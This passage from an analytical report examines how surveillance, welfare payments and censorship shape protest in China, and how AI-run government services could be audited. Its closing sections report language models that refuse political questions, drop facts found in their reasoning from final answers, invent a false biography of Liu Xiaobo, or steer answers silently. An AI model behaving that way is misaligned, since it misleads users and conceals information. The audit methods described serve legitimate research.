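Vortherms praises the research but asks under what conditions seepage happens. She warns that without an answer, readers may assume that concern with public order has taken over every area of Chinese policy. Pan's own data give reason for caution, since only 28 of the 88 neighbourhoods with data had well-known block captains. The survey covered central districts of large cities, while nearly three quarters of Dibao recipients in 2014 lived in the countryside.

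A government might also support former prisoners simply to keep them from reoffending, as many democracies do. Some Chinese cities guarantee prisoners Dibao on release. *Buying time* quotes Pan's reply that this interpretation means accepting the Chinese state's definition of crime, which includes political dissent and religious practice. That is a good answer for the Zhao family but a weaker one for someone convicted of theft. The case studies show convincingly that some officials use Dibao for control, but the statistics do not show what share of payments serves that purpose.

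### What to measure in a benefits system

The most direct indicator is whether political status predicts who gets paid among equally needy households:

gap = share of eligible targeted households paid − share of other eligible households paid.

In the invented example above, the gap is 100% − 17% = 83 points. Without political selection, it should be close to zero once households are matched on income, health and family size. A negative gap would suggest the state was using benefits to punish people. The comparison has to include everyone who qualifies, because data on applicants alone would leave out people like the street vendor.

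An AI-run system could make this much easier to check. If it worked out eligibility from tax and employment records, it would produce a list of households that qualified but got nothing, which Pan never had. An auditor could also run a case twice, with and without the prison record, to see whether the decision changed. But if the system identified former prisoners by a two-year gap in employment, deleting the prison record would make no difference. Comparing actual payments would reveal the pattern, but the auditor would need to know who was on the police's list.

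The second indicator is how much discretion officials have. Researchers could give several committees the same file and count how often they disagreed. A fixed version of a program would normally treat identical files alike, and its logs could record each time an official overrode it. Discretion would then move to the people who write the rules and enter the data. If a block captain's notes went into a "household risk" score, the score could reflect political judgments even if the program calculated it the same way for every household.

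Payments may also change after someone complains or petitions. Pan cites a county in Jiangxi province that gave veterans 100 yuan a month after they petitioned together in 2006, and doubled it when they petitioned again the next year. An audit should therefore look for increases as well as cuts, and should separate political petitions from complaints about a wrong payment, which ought to change the amount. With dated logs, auditors could easily compare petitioners with similar recipients who stayed quiet. That comparison would miss a case like Mr Li's, because he got Dibao before he had petitioned. A system that predicted petitions from private messages could likewise adjust payments before anyone complained. Such precise targeting might also give a government less reason to spend on everyone else.

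The last indicator is whether welfare and security agencies share data. When Pan did her research, they often shared it poorly. She heard of committees that kept paying Dibao to a resident who had been in prison for a year. Informants filled some of the gaps, and the political scientist Minxin Pei estimates that China has as many as 15 million active ones, according to China Books Review's *China's Surveillance State* (2024). An AI-run system could connect the databases directly. Access logs would then record each time a police officer looked up a claimant, whereas a conversation on a doorstep leaves no such record. But if the police received a copy of the whole welfare database every night, the log would record only a routine transfer, not whom they searched for.

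Automation could also remove the people who made Pan's study possible. Block captains and committee members told her whom they visited and why. Committees posted recipients' names on public noticeboards, so neighbours could see that a former prisoner was getting money they had been refused. If payments arrived privately on a phone and software did the monitoring, researchers would have no block captains to interview, and neighbours would see much less to complain about. Researchers would have to ask recipients what the system asked them and whether they thought the money depended on their answers. Recipients afraid of losing the money would need a survey method that hides their true answers, such as one that uses a private coin toss.

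## Digital surveillance, protest and public spending in Chinese localities

In the Dibao programme, officials used payments to keep watch on particular households. If computers did the watching instead, a government might see less reason to spend money on its citizens. Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) tested a version of this idea in Chinese counties, and *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), studied whether facial recognition helps Chinese police control unrest. Both studies draw heavily on budgets or purchasing contracts, which governments keep for their own reasons and sometimes publish.

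### Why better information could mean fewer public services

Xu divides a ruler's opponents into radicals, who are likely to organise a protest, and moderates, who might join one. Both hide their opinions, so the ruler cannot tell them apart. The ruler can win over the moderates by funding clinics, schools and pensions for everyone, which leaves the radicals with too few followers to be dangerous. If the ruler can identify the radicals, it is cheaper to arrest or harass them and spend less on everyone else.

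Suppose that services good enough to keep the moderates at home would cost a county 50 million yuan a year. Arresting the radicals would cost only 5 million but would work only if the police found them, which has a probability of *f*. A protest would cost the county 100 million. The expected cost of relying on arrests, in millions, is then

5 + 100 × (1 − *f*).

If *f* is 0.3, this comes to 75 million and services are cheaper. If surveillance raises *f* to 0.8, it comes to 25 million and arrests are cheaper. On cost alone, the county should switch to arrests when *f* passes 0.55.

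Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that do not depend on revenue from oil or similar sources. Payments to individual opponents, such as those made through Dibao, play little part in the theory because radicals are expensive to buy off and might take the money and protest anyway.

### Counties that completed their surveillance early

The test uses the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China built in phases. The first phase connected population databases to internet monitoring and to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. When a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

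In 2006 the Ministry of Public Security gave awards to about 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, for their work on this phase. Xu treated them as having finished by 2005 and the other 280 as having finished later, then used a method called difference-in-differences to compare how much each group changed. If security spending rose by 6 million yuan in the early counties and by 4 million in the others, the estimated effect of finishing early is 2 million. This estimate is correct only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption is more believable because their security spending had followed roughly parallel paths before 2006.

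The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and city districts, in waves completed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Xu studied its effects using a US government database of political prisoners, which had usable records of 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017.

| Phase | Outcome | Estimated effect per county |
|---|---|---|
| Databases and internet monitoring | Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | 3.6% to 11.6% higher |
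| | Welfare spending | 31 million yuan lower |
| | Agriculture spending | 10 million yuan lower |
| | Education spending | no clear change |
| Street cameras | Activists detained per year | 0.04 to 0.11 more |
| | Hospital beds | 2.4% fewer |
| | Grain production | 4.7% lower |
| | Welfare centres and school pupils | no clear change |

The ranges reflect different statistical models and, for detentions, whether the analysis includes Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing. "Lower" means lower than in the comparison counties. Xu stresses that spending on services in surveillance counties grew more slowly, and that these counties did not cut services outright.

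The evidence on detentions is fairly strong. Before the cameras arrived, detentions in counties in the last camera wave followed almost the same trend as in counties that never joined, and then the two groups diverged. The average county had 0.13 known detentions a year, so an extra 0.1 is a large relative increase, though it is only one more detention per county in a decade. By 2017 the groups had converged again. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest or that dissidents may have learned to hide, but could not test either explanation.

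The results on welfare are more doubtful. The budget data end in 2007, only two years after the first phase. Counties whose police won an award for building a surveillance system may also have had unusually ambitious officials, who might have neglected welfare anyway. Xu's figures are consistent with this explanation. Spending on welfare, education and agriculture was about 45 million yuan lower in total, while security spending was only 29 million higher. Because the analysis holds each county's total spending constant, the remaining 16 million must have gone to something else. Xu notes that county leaders who save money on services can put it into large development projects, which help their careers.

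The results for the camera phase rely partly on farm output, which depends on much more than public spending and might fall because a county is building on its fields. The data on services also leave out city districts, where many of the cameras were. Xu's study therefore gives stronger evidence that surveillance increases repression than that it reduces benefits.

### Whether facial recognition reduces unrest

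Beraja and colleagues collected 2,997,105 Chinese government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched them to a list of 7,837 facial-recognition firms. They found 28,023 contracts between these firms and the police or other security bodies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people. They measured unrest using 9,267 events between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news articles.

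Unrest led local security agencies to buy more facial-recognition technology and cameras. For every 18 or so extra incidents of unrest in a quarter (one standard deviation), they signed about 0.7 more facial-recognition contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. A year after buying facial recognition, police forces hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

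Beraja and colleagues also used weather to isolate unrest unrelated to local politics. This gave an effect almost twice the simpler estimate of 0.20 standard deviations, but the result depends on how the method randomly divides the data. Across 100 random divisions, the median was 0.24, close to the simpler estimate.

Because unrest leads to purchases, comparing places with and without facial recognition would not show whether it works. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether the same trigger set off less unrest where the police already had more of it. An algorithm searched 18 weather measurements, such as thunder, visibility and air pressure, for combinations that predicted unrest, especially on days with unrest elsewhere in China. Let *W* be how favourable a quarter's weather was to unrest, and *A* how much facial recognition the local security agencies had bought by the previous quarter.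 With everything measured in standard deviations from the average, the estimate is

unrest = 0.92 × *W* − 0.23 × *W* × *A* − 0.01 × *A* + other factors.

Where purchases are average, *A* is 0 and a one-point rise in *W* increases unrest by 0.92. Where purchases are one standard deviation higher, the same change in weather increases it by 0.69, a quarter less. The margin of error is wide, and the true reduction could be from roughly zero to a half. The estimated reduction is more than half for a measure that combines facial recognition with cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference.

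In a quarter with average weather, *W* is 0 and extra facial recognition hardly changes the amount of unrest. So the study offers some evidence that facial recognition weakens the response to a trigger, but little evidence that it reduces unrest in general.

Places that buy facial recognition might cope better with bad weather for other reasons. A rich city may have good drains, so that a storm causes less damage and less anger. Beraja and colleagues checked for such explanations by looking at AI bought by public banks, hospitals and schools, which should also be common in well-run cities but should not stop protests. The estimated reduction was 0.04 for this AI, compared with 0.23 for facial recognition, and could easily be due to chance. This is helpful but not decisive, because the gap between the two estimates is only about one and a half times its standard error.

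### Protests that never reach the news

GDELT's reliance on news is a more serious concern, because news reports miss most Chinese protests. *Protest Event Analysis Meets Autocracy* (Göbel and Steinhardt, 2022) used reports of about 3,100 protests in three Chinese megacities. Social media covered 115 times as many protests as English-language international news did, and 74 times as many as domestic news. The social media data also matched rainfall and public holidays more closely, as one would expect of a more accurate count. In addition, only about a quarter of the GDELT events in the study were protests. The rest were demands or threats, such as a threat to boycott something.

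Protests that make the news are a biased sample. Zhang, Lu and Bai (2023), in *Selection and Description Bias in Protest Reporting by Government and News Media*, studied protests that individuals had posted about on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. News organisations' accounts covered 6.3% of these protests and government accounts covered 0.4%. The news accounts tended to avoid protests against the government, which matter most for contestation.

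Beraja and colleagues defend their data by arguing that Chinese censors have generally not targeted local unrest, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. Low coverage alone would not distort the estimated reduction. If the news always reported 2% of events, a 25% drop in reported events would still mean a 25% drop in real ones. But coverage might fall as surveillance improves, since police who can identify a protester can also identify a journalist's source. If coverage fell from 2% to 1.5%, the measured response to a trigger would drop by 25% even if the real response stayed the same.

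*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* (2026), a conference paper, combines 136,330 protests with 8.2 million street-view images, in which software located surveillance cameras. It uses no news reports. The number of protests matches the Weibo collection that Zhang and colleagues used, which ends in mid-2017. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, particularly if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone had no reliable effect on a city's total, but they reduced protests within about 200 metres in the most heavily monitored areas. Some of those protests may have moved a few streets away.

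This agrees with Beraja and colleagues' results on cameras and makes it less likely that missing news reports are the whole explanation. It also fits the idea that police prevent protest mainly by finding the organisers. However, facial recognition and protest are only correlated across cities, and people could also post less on social media where they fear that the police will identify them.

### Measuring how protest responds to a shock

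Beraja and colleagues' method suggests one indicator for AI-mediated governance is how strongly protest responds to an event that would normally provoke it. Suppose a month of factory closures leaves 10,000 workers unpaid in an invented city. The table shows what happens before and after the police install a surveillance system.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Protests in an ordinary month | 5 | 5 |
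| Protests in a month with closures | 25 | 10 |
| Months with closures each year | 1 | 3 |
| Protests each year | 80 | 75 |
| Extra protests per 1,000 unpaid workers | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The yearly total barely changes because the economy got worse just as protest became harder, but the response to closures falls by three quarters. This indicator also works better than the prevention index in places where people are content, because even a city without grievances will develop some when its largest factory stops paying wages.

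A weaker response can also have a good cause. An AI-run benefits office might detect the missing wages and pay the workers within a day, leaving them with little to protest about. Researchers could check the payment records, or study shocks that money does not easily fix, such as a death in police custody. If people stopped protesting about those too, faster benefits would be an unlikely explanation.

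They would also need places for comparison. If the response in a similar city without the system fell from 2.0 to 1.6 over the same period, something other than surveillance probably explains part of the change in the first city. Beraja and colleagues had data on 344 prefectures that bought equipment at different times. The indicator would be much easier to use if a country introduced its system region by region and published the dates, because switching on a national system overnight would leave no regions without it for comparison.

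Protests can have triggers other than weather, such as news of protests in another city. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) used the rapid growth of Weibo's network between Chinese cities to study how protests and strikes spread from one city to another. Researchers could test whether news of a strike still sets off strikes in connected cities after the police there have bought facial recognition.

The response to an extraordinary shock may be strong even where the response to ordinary shocks is weak. China already had extensive surveillance in 2022, yet Freedom House documented 216 protests that year against the government's zero-COVID policy. The protests peaked in late November, and the health authorities effectively ended the policy a week later. Researchers should therefore specify what kind of shock an estimate covers.

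### How governments and opponents adapt to technology

Technology can help the opposition too, since phones and social media make it easier to organise. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, built a model in which new technology lowers costs for both sides. The government chooses how much effort to put into prevention while the opposition chooses how much to put into mobilising. Let *r* be the chance that the government stops the opposition from organising, and *m* the chance that an organised opposition brings the government down. The government then falls with probability

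*m* × (1 − *r*).

Each side weighs this against the cost of its effort. In a simple version, prevention costs the government *a* × *r*²/2 and mobilising costs the opposition *c* × *m*²/2, where *a* and *c* are lower when technology is better. Staying in power is worth 1 to the government, and removing it is worth 1 to the opposition. If each side makes its best choice given what the other does, the result is

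*r* = 1/(1 + *ac*) and *m* = *a*/(1 + *ac*).

The table starts with both costs at 2 and shows what happens when technology halves one or both of them.

| | Chance of prevention | Chance that an organised opposition wins | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old technology | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| Cheaper for both | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Cheaper only for the government | 33% | 33% | 22% |
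| Cheaper only for the opposition | 33% | 67% | 44% |

Prevention increases in every case, even when the technology helps only the opposition, because the government expects more trouble and acts earlier. Dragu and Lupu prove this under much more general assumptions. The chance that the government falls can increase or decrease.

In the model's example, when technology becomes cheaper for both sides, an organised opposition wins more often than before. Someone who studied only organised movements would conclude that technology had weakened the government, because they would miss the movements that never formed. For the same reason, Dragu and Lupu warn that a fall in killings and arrests of protesters does not necessarily mean more respect for human rights.

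Surveillance can also encourage dissent. In Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent*, a government that lacks information must decide whether to repress. Citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, which can create a climate of fear. But the government also learns from surveillance how people feel about the status quo, so citizens who share some public information have a reason to draw its attention to a problem by protesting together. Their coordination distorts what the government learns and reduces expected repression. Krakowski (2022) also describes research in which surveillance drove people to protest.

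If Nandong is right, a city's response to factory closures could stay strong or even grow under surveillance because protest has become a way to inform the authorities. That would benefit unpaid workers, but it would not show that anyone could replace the mayor. Researchers should therefore record what protesters ask for. A city could have as many protests as before and still lose an important part of contestation if wage protests continued but calls for officials to resign disappeared.

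The effects of surveillance may also fade. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two Chinese pilot projects that coincided with national surveys. They argue that surveillance makes people comply more with everyday rules, but that this effect weakens as people get used to surveillance and revise their estimate of the risk. A measurement taken six months after a system starts could therefore exaggerate its lasting effect on *v*, the term in the protest formula for people's willingness to act.

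### Surveillance of the people who do the watching

A government that predicts a protest still needs someone to act on the prediction. In China that person is often a grid worker, who monitors a small area and settles disputes there. *Grid Managers, the Moral Logic of Guan, and State–Society Dynamics in China* puts a grid at 100 to 300 households and the number of workers at up to 1.4 million if every post is filled. Minxin Pei, whose estimate of informant numbers appears in the section on Dibao, thinks such people matter more than the technology, according to Cheung's interview *Minxin Pei* (2024).

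Local staff who don't want to do this work may skip patrols, invent reports or avoid a confrontation by ignoring a neighbour's plans. Many neighbourhoods try to discourage this by scoring staff out of ten each month, according to interviews published by the Social Science Research Council. Staff lose the most points when a resident's complaint turns into collective action, so they have a strong reason to settle complaints early, but also to hide them.

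The sociologist Han Zhang studied the effects of putting grid workers, as well as citizens, under digital surveillance. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes the research, which uses 51,611 procurement contracts to distinguish equipment for watching citizens from equipment for watching staff. Grid workers must carry phones that track their movements and upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Cities that introduced such monitoring had a statistically significant decrease in protests. Zhang argues that monitoring staff costs less than mass surveillance and is more acceptable to the public.

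Like Beraja and colleagues, Zhang had to deal with cities choosing when to buy equipment, since a city that starts tracking its grid workers may also be tightening control in other ways. The decrease is also ambiguous, because workers who can no longer skip visits may solve more problems, such as a broken heating system, or report more organisers to the police. Records of what workers did after each complaint would help distinguish these explanations.

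Zhang's work suggests that officials' ability to quietly decline to help with repression is a safeguard, and that an AI-run government could remove it without any change in the law. A clerk who sympathises with a petitioner can lose a form or arrive late. Software that checks every visit, or replaces the clerk, would take away that option. Evidence of this change would appear in purchases of staff-tracking systems and body cameras, and in the number of times officials overrode an instruction. Contracts for cameras in public places would reveal little about it.

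### Following security spending, arrests and services together

A second indicator, suggested by Xu's study, is how security spending, arrests of activists and services for everyone change relative to each other. Each is hard to interpret alone, because security spending might rise in response to burglary, and arrests might fall either because activists are free to act or because they have given up.

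| Security spending | Arrests of activists | Services for everyone | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Growing more slowly than elsewhere | Repression is replacing benefits, as Xu predicts |
| Rising | Rising | Growing quickly | Higher revenue is paying for both |
| Rising | Steady | Growing quickly | Ordinary policing, or control without arrests |
| Falling | Falling | Growing quickly | Real consent, or prevention that has become cheap |

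The pattern in the last row is the hardest to interpret, and AI makes it more likely. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer people after buying facial recognition, which suggests that a government could spend less on security and still control people more closely. If arrests also fell once most organisers had been detained or frightened, as may have happened in Xu's counties by 2017, all three figures would look like those of a country becoming freer. The response to shocks would then be more informative, because workers who haven't been paid should still protest even if they really do consent to their government.

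Budgets also omit some surveillance spending. Beijing paid for most of the Golden Shield Project, so that cost does not appear in the county accounts that Xu used, and the yearbooks with those accounts stopped after the 2007 figures. Procurement records can fill part of the gap. The news site ChinaFile used them to estimate that Chinese governments spent $2.1 billion on surveillance cameras between 2016 and 2020, a figure that *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) cites. But a government can stop publishing contracts, and it may not need a special contract to use general-purpose AI for surveillance. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes accounts, since banned by OpenAI, that used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media, which would not show up on an invoice for the chatbot.

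### Whether good services and tight control can last together

Xu's theory gives reason to doubt that a government would deliver excellent services while steadily removing people's ability to oppose it. If rulers provide services mainly to keep moderates from protesting, better surveillance removes much of their reason to do so. The same would be true in Desai and colleagues' model of the authoritarian bargain.

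Growth from AI could delay cuts in the amount spent on services for a long time. Suppose a state spends 40 of its 100 billion in revenue on services. AI then doubles its revenue to 200 billion, while better surveillance leads it to cut the share for services from 40% to 30%. Spending on services still rises to 60 billion. Citizens get better clinics, and measures such as the Human Development Index probably improve, but services receive 20 billion less than they would have at the old share. Xu found the same kind of loss in Chinese counties, where spending on services grew more slowly but didn't fall. Tests of the theory in fast-growing countries should therefore compare the share of revenue spent on services with the share in similar places that have less surveillance.

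AI could also make services cheaper. If software handled most routine medical advice and paperwork, a ruler might keep providing these services because they cost so little, even if surveillance had made them unnecessary for preventing protest. In the county example, arrests have an expected cost of 25 million yuan when *f* is 0.8, so the ruler would choose arrests over services that cost 50 million but not over services that cost 15 million. The share of revenue spent on services could then fall for the harmless reason that they cost less, so researchers would also need to check waiting times and the number of people served.

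Other effects of growth would make the theory's prediction more likely to come true. The evidence from export prices suggested that governments use windfalls to prevent more protest. Surveillance can also contribute to growth. Beraja and colleagues found that in the two years after a first security contract from a place with recent unrest, facial-recognition firms produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, many of them for commercial customers. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. A government could therefore treat political control as industrial policy.

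The source of a government's revenue also matters. A government that taxes wages needs healthy and educated workers, whatever it knows about their opinions. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies and data centres would need them less. It would resemble an oil exporter, and Xu's theory does not cover oil exporters. These states can afford generous benefits, but their citizens have little economic power to insist on them.

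A fall in revenue would be a good test of why a government had been generous. A government that provided services because it cared about its citizens, or because it needed their support, would try to protect clinics and pensions, while one that relied mainly on surveillance could cut them first without reducing its security budget.

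## Test messages to officials, censors and government chatbots

Protest counts, security alerts and arrest records all depend on somebody dissenting first. In an audit experiment, researchers supply the dissent themselves. They write requests that differ in only one feature, randomly assign which version each recipient gets, and compare the responses. Researchers have long tested employers this way, with CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. In messages to a government, the difference might be a sentence that hints at a protest.

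Test messages help with State D, the invented country where nobody has a grievance and which got the worst possible score on the prevention index. They would show how officials there would treat critics if any appeared. They do not help with State C, where the state blocks nobody but fear keeps people at home, because the researcher who writes the message is not afraid. In the protest formula, test messages provide evidence about *b*, the chance that the state blocks an attempt, but not about *v*, people's willingness to try.

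### Requests for welfare with a threat attached

Most Chinese county governments have websites where residents can post questions. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) posted a letter on 2,103 of these sites, covering 73% of all counties. In the letter, an invented man said that he and his wife were out of work and that he had a sick mother and a schoolboy son to support. The residents' committee had told him he did not qualify for Dibao, and he asked the county to help him get it.

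Some counties received only this letter. In others, the man added that people around him had the same problem and that they would work out what they could do together if the county didn't help. In a third version, he threatened to report the problem to higher officials, and in a fourth, he mentioned that he was a loyal, long-standing party member.

| Addition to the letter | Letters | Any reply | Reply that anyone could read |
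|---|---|---|---|
| None | 519 | 32% | 21% |
| Hint of collective action | 525 | 42% | 32% |
| Threat to tell superiors | 531 | 40% | 26% |
| Party loyalty | 528 | 36% | 25% |

Both threats clearly increased the reply rate. The small increase from loyalty could be due to chance. Only the hint of collective action clearly increased public replies. It also brought more replies with detailed advice, such as the income limit and where to apply.

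Officials therefore appear to reward people who threaten to organise, at least with information. But the experiment could not show whether a real family would have received the money, or what would have happened to the man afterwards. In one typical unhelpful reply, officials complained that he had not given his address, which could be used either to help him or to send police to his home. In the Qingdao case from Pan's research on Dibao, Mr Li received both money and visits after threatening to protest.

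### Which posts Chinese censors removed

*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) studied the censorship of posts that people write to each other rather than to officials. In the first half of 2011, the researchers used software to download posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors could read them, then kept checking which ones disappeared. They collected 3.67 million posts on 85 topics and analysed a random sample of 127,283. Censors removed about 13%, mostly within a day.

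Online discussion comes in bursts, so the researchers found 87 of them and identified the event behind each. Some events had what they call collective action potential, such as a riot or the arrest of a known protest organiser. During bursts about these events, the removal rate was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. It did not rise during bursts about government policy or other news.

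King and colleagues then separated critical posts from supportive ones. Censors removed about 80% of posts about three collective action events and about 10% of posts about three policy topics, and in both cases they treated critics and supporters alike. They left up a furious attack on the one-child policy. After a man bombed government buildings over the demolition of his home, they deleted a post that condemned him and praised the government's compensation payments. The main exception was criticism of the censors, which they removed all the time. The researchers concluded that Chinese people were "individually free but collectively in chains".

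The earlier study was not an audit, because other people had written the posts and the researchers could not see those that software had blocked before publication. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) therefore had assistants write 1,200 posts, which they submitted to 100 sites between April and July 2013. Each post was about either a collective action event or other news, and either supported or criticised the government. The same assistants wrote all four kinds. Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event, while criticising the government made no clear difference.

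Chinese censors removed posts that merely discussed a protest, including those that took the government's side. People often summarise this work inaccurately, saying that China allows criticism but removes calls for collective action.

The experiment also revealed a large amount of censorship that the earlier study had missed. Software held 40% of the posts for review, and 63% of those never appeared, which is a quarter of everything submitted. The software used crude keyword lists and held slightly more supportive posts than critical ones, apparently because praise for an anti-corruption policy contains the word "corruption". Many critics therefore lost their posts, though probably not because they had been critical.

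### Challenges to the finding

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) point out in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* that many of the posts from 2011 coincided with official campaigns that asked the public to criticise policy proposals. Censors may have left those posts up because the government had requested them, so tolerance of unsolicited criticism could be lower than the study suggests. Gueorguiev and Malesky recommend "a more conservative version" of the original claim.

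Their objection does not apply directly to the 2013 experiment, in which King and colleagues wrote the posts themselves. But they chose policy topics that people were already discussing widely, so a topic that censors had stifled from the start would not have qualified.

Censors may also have treated challenges to one-party rule more harshly than complaints about a policy. King and colleagues found uncensored posts in favour of multi-party competition, but they gave examples rather than a removal rate, so their findings do not rule this out. *Specificity, Conflict, and Focal Point* (Tai and Fu, 2020) compared 2,280 censored WeChat articles with similar ones that survived, and concluded that existing theories do not fully explain what censors remove.

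Censors also left up many posts about protests. *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2024) found about 4 million Weibo posts between 2009 and 2013 that mentioned protests or strikes, though very few helped people organise one. The study of 2011 posts had left out short-message services like Weibo, which may explain part of the difference. Even with so few posts about organising, news of protests was enough to spread unrest. Because of Weibo, a protest in one city raised the chance of another elsewhere within two days by 34% of its average level.

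A government may accept this risk because the posts are useful to it. *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2017) found that posts about protests helped predict them. Leaving a critic's post online may also make the critic easier to watch.

There is good evidence that Chinese censors in 2011–2013 treated discussion of protests much more harshly than ordinary criticism. The evidence that criticism had no effect at all on removal is weaker. The government tightened its control of the media after 2013, so the removal rates are a poor guide to China today.

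### Good service without the right to organise

Even the conservative version of the finding means that a government can answer complaints and still stop people from organising. Measures of how well it handles complaints would hardly register the second fact. Suppose an AI-run city receives 10,000 messages in a month. Of these, 9,900 are individual complaints, and the system solves 95% of them within an hour. The other 100 invite people to a meeting about replacing the mayor, and the system blocks every one. If people are satisfied whenever they get what they wanted, satisfaction is

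(0.95 × 9,900 + 0 × 100) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 94%.

If the city had treated the invitations as well as it treated the complaints, the figure would have been 95%, so suppressing all organised opposition lowers the mayor's figure by one percentage point.

Reply speed is no better a measure. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in how quickly counties replied to the four letters, even though the threats changed how many counties replied and what they wrote.

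An AI assistant could also make organising harder without blocking anything. When Chinese officials publicly answered a message hinting at collective action, other families with the same problem could read the exchange. If an assistant answered each family in a private chat, no family would see that hundreds of neighbours had asked the same question.

### Testing a government assistant

Researchers could adapt these experiments for a government that hands services to AI agents, as the United Arab Emirates plans to do. They could invent a city whose residents ask an assistant for everything from bus passes to room bookings, then test the assistant with four versions of a request about the mayor's rent policy.

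| | Supports the policy | Opposes the policy |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Asks how to send the mayor a letter of praise | Asks how to send the mayor a letter of criticism |
| A group | Books a hall for 40 tenants who support it | Books a hall for 40 tenants who oppose it |

If the researchers tested only the two hall bookings, an assistant that followed the same rule as the Chinese censors would refuse both, and the researchers would conclude that it treated the mayor's opponents fairly. They should also try to book the hall for a choir of 40, in case the assistant is refusing all large groups for fire safety.

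The researchers would then record several outcomes:

| Outcome | What to record | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Whether the assistant refuses, and in what form | The hall is already full |
| Delay | Time until the final decision, not just the first reply | A person must approve every large event |
| Wording | Omitted facts, warnings, requests for extra personal details | Some requests need a longer answer |
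| Referral to police | Whether the system passes on the request or the sender's name | Police receive a list of all large events |
| Later treatment | The sender's benefits, permits and inspections over the next year | Ordinary changes in circumstances |

The form of a refusal can help show what caused it. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes error messages, canned refusals that repeat the same text, and refusals that the model generates for a particular request. It assumes that errors and canned refusals occur when the request or the draft answer triggers a moderation rule. Researchers can detect canned refusals by looking for identical replies to clearly different requests. If a government assistant gave such replies, researchers would have reason to ask who wrote the rule.

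Suppose the researchers send 500 neutral requests and 500 political ones, and the assistant answers 35% of the neutral requests and 25% of the political ones. The difference is 10 points, with a standard error of

√(0.35 × 0.65/500 + 0.25 × 0.75/500) ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 16 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Measuring a gap to within 2 points would take about 4,000 messages per group.

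Rare outcomes are much harder to study. If the system referred 1 in 1,000 neutral requests and 5 in 1,000 political ones to the police, groups of 500 of each would produce an average of 0.5 and 2.5 referrals. Chance could easily hide or imitate that gap, although a fivefold difference would matter greatly to the people affected.

The researchers could easily send thousands of messages to a chatbot, but 500 copies of one request show only how the system treats that wording. They would need many different requests, and the calculation above assumes that the answers are independent.

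### Audits of political censorship in language models

Researchers have already audited the language models that such assistants might use. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, generally in 100 separate conversations each. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

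Some answers were worse than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. An answer about internet censorship left out the system that blocks foreign websites. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 8% of BaiChuan's, so an audit that counted only refusals would have made DeepSeek look much better than BaiChuan.

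China requires AI companies to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a security assessment before they offer many services to the public. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed the mandatory registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Pan and Xu think these rules may be an important cause of the refusals. Chinese and American models differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability is unlikely to explain the refusals. But the study compares models at particular times, so it cannot prove that the rules caused the difference.

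A model can also refuse a question for safety reasons. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) deals with this by asking the question again without its political content. If the model refuses the original but answers the new version, politics is the more likely reason for the refusal. This is similar to an audit experiment in which the choir's hall booking is the depoliticised version.

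Omissions are harder to detect because an answer with facts left out still looks ordinary. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares DeepSeek's written reasoning with its final answers and finds facts in the reasoning that are missing from the answers. An auditor could do the same with a government assistant, but only if the government gave access to the assistant's reasoning.

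*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) warns that a model may steer every answer without refusing any question. The same model may also behave differently in English and Chinese, or when someone runs it on their own computer instead of through the company's service. An audit should therefore test the version that citizens use, in the languages they speak. Using another AI to grade the answers is risky, because AI judges reported political framing two to three times as often as human judges did.

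A government that buys a foreign model could get biased answers without asking for them. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both American models, gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. These audits cover only what models write, but a government assistant can also cancel a booking or flag an account. A model that discusses Tiananmen openly might still do either.

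### Laws that require automated removal

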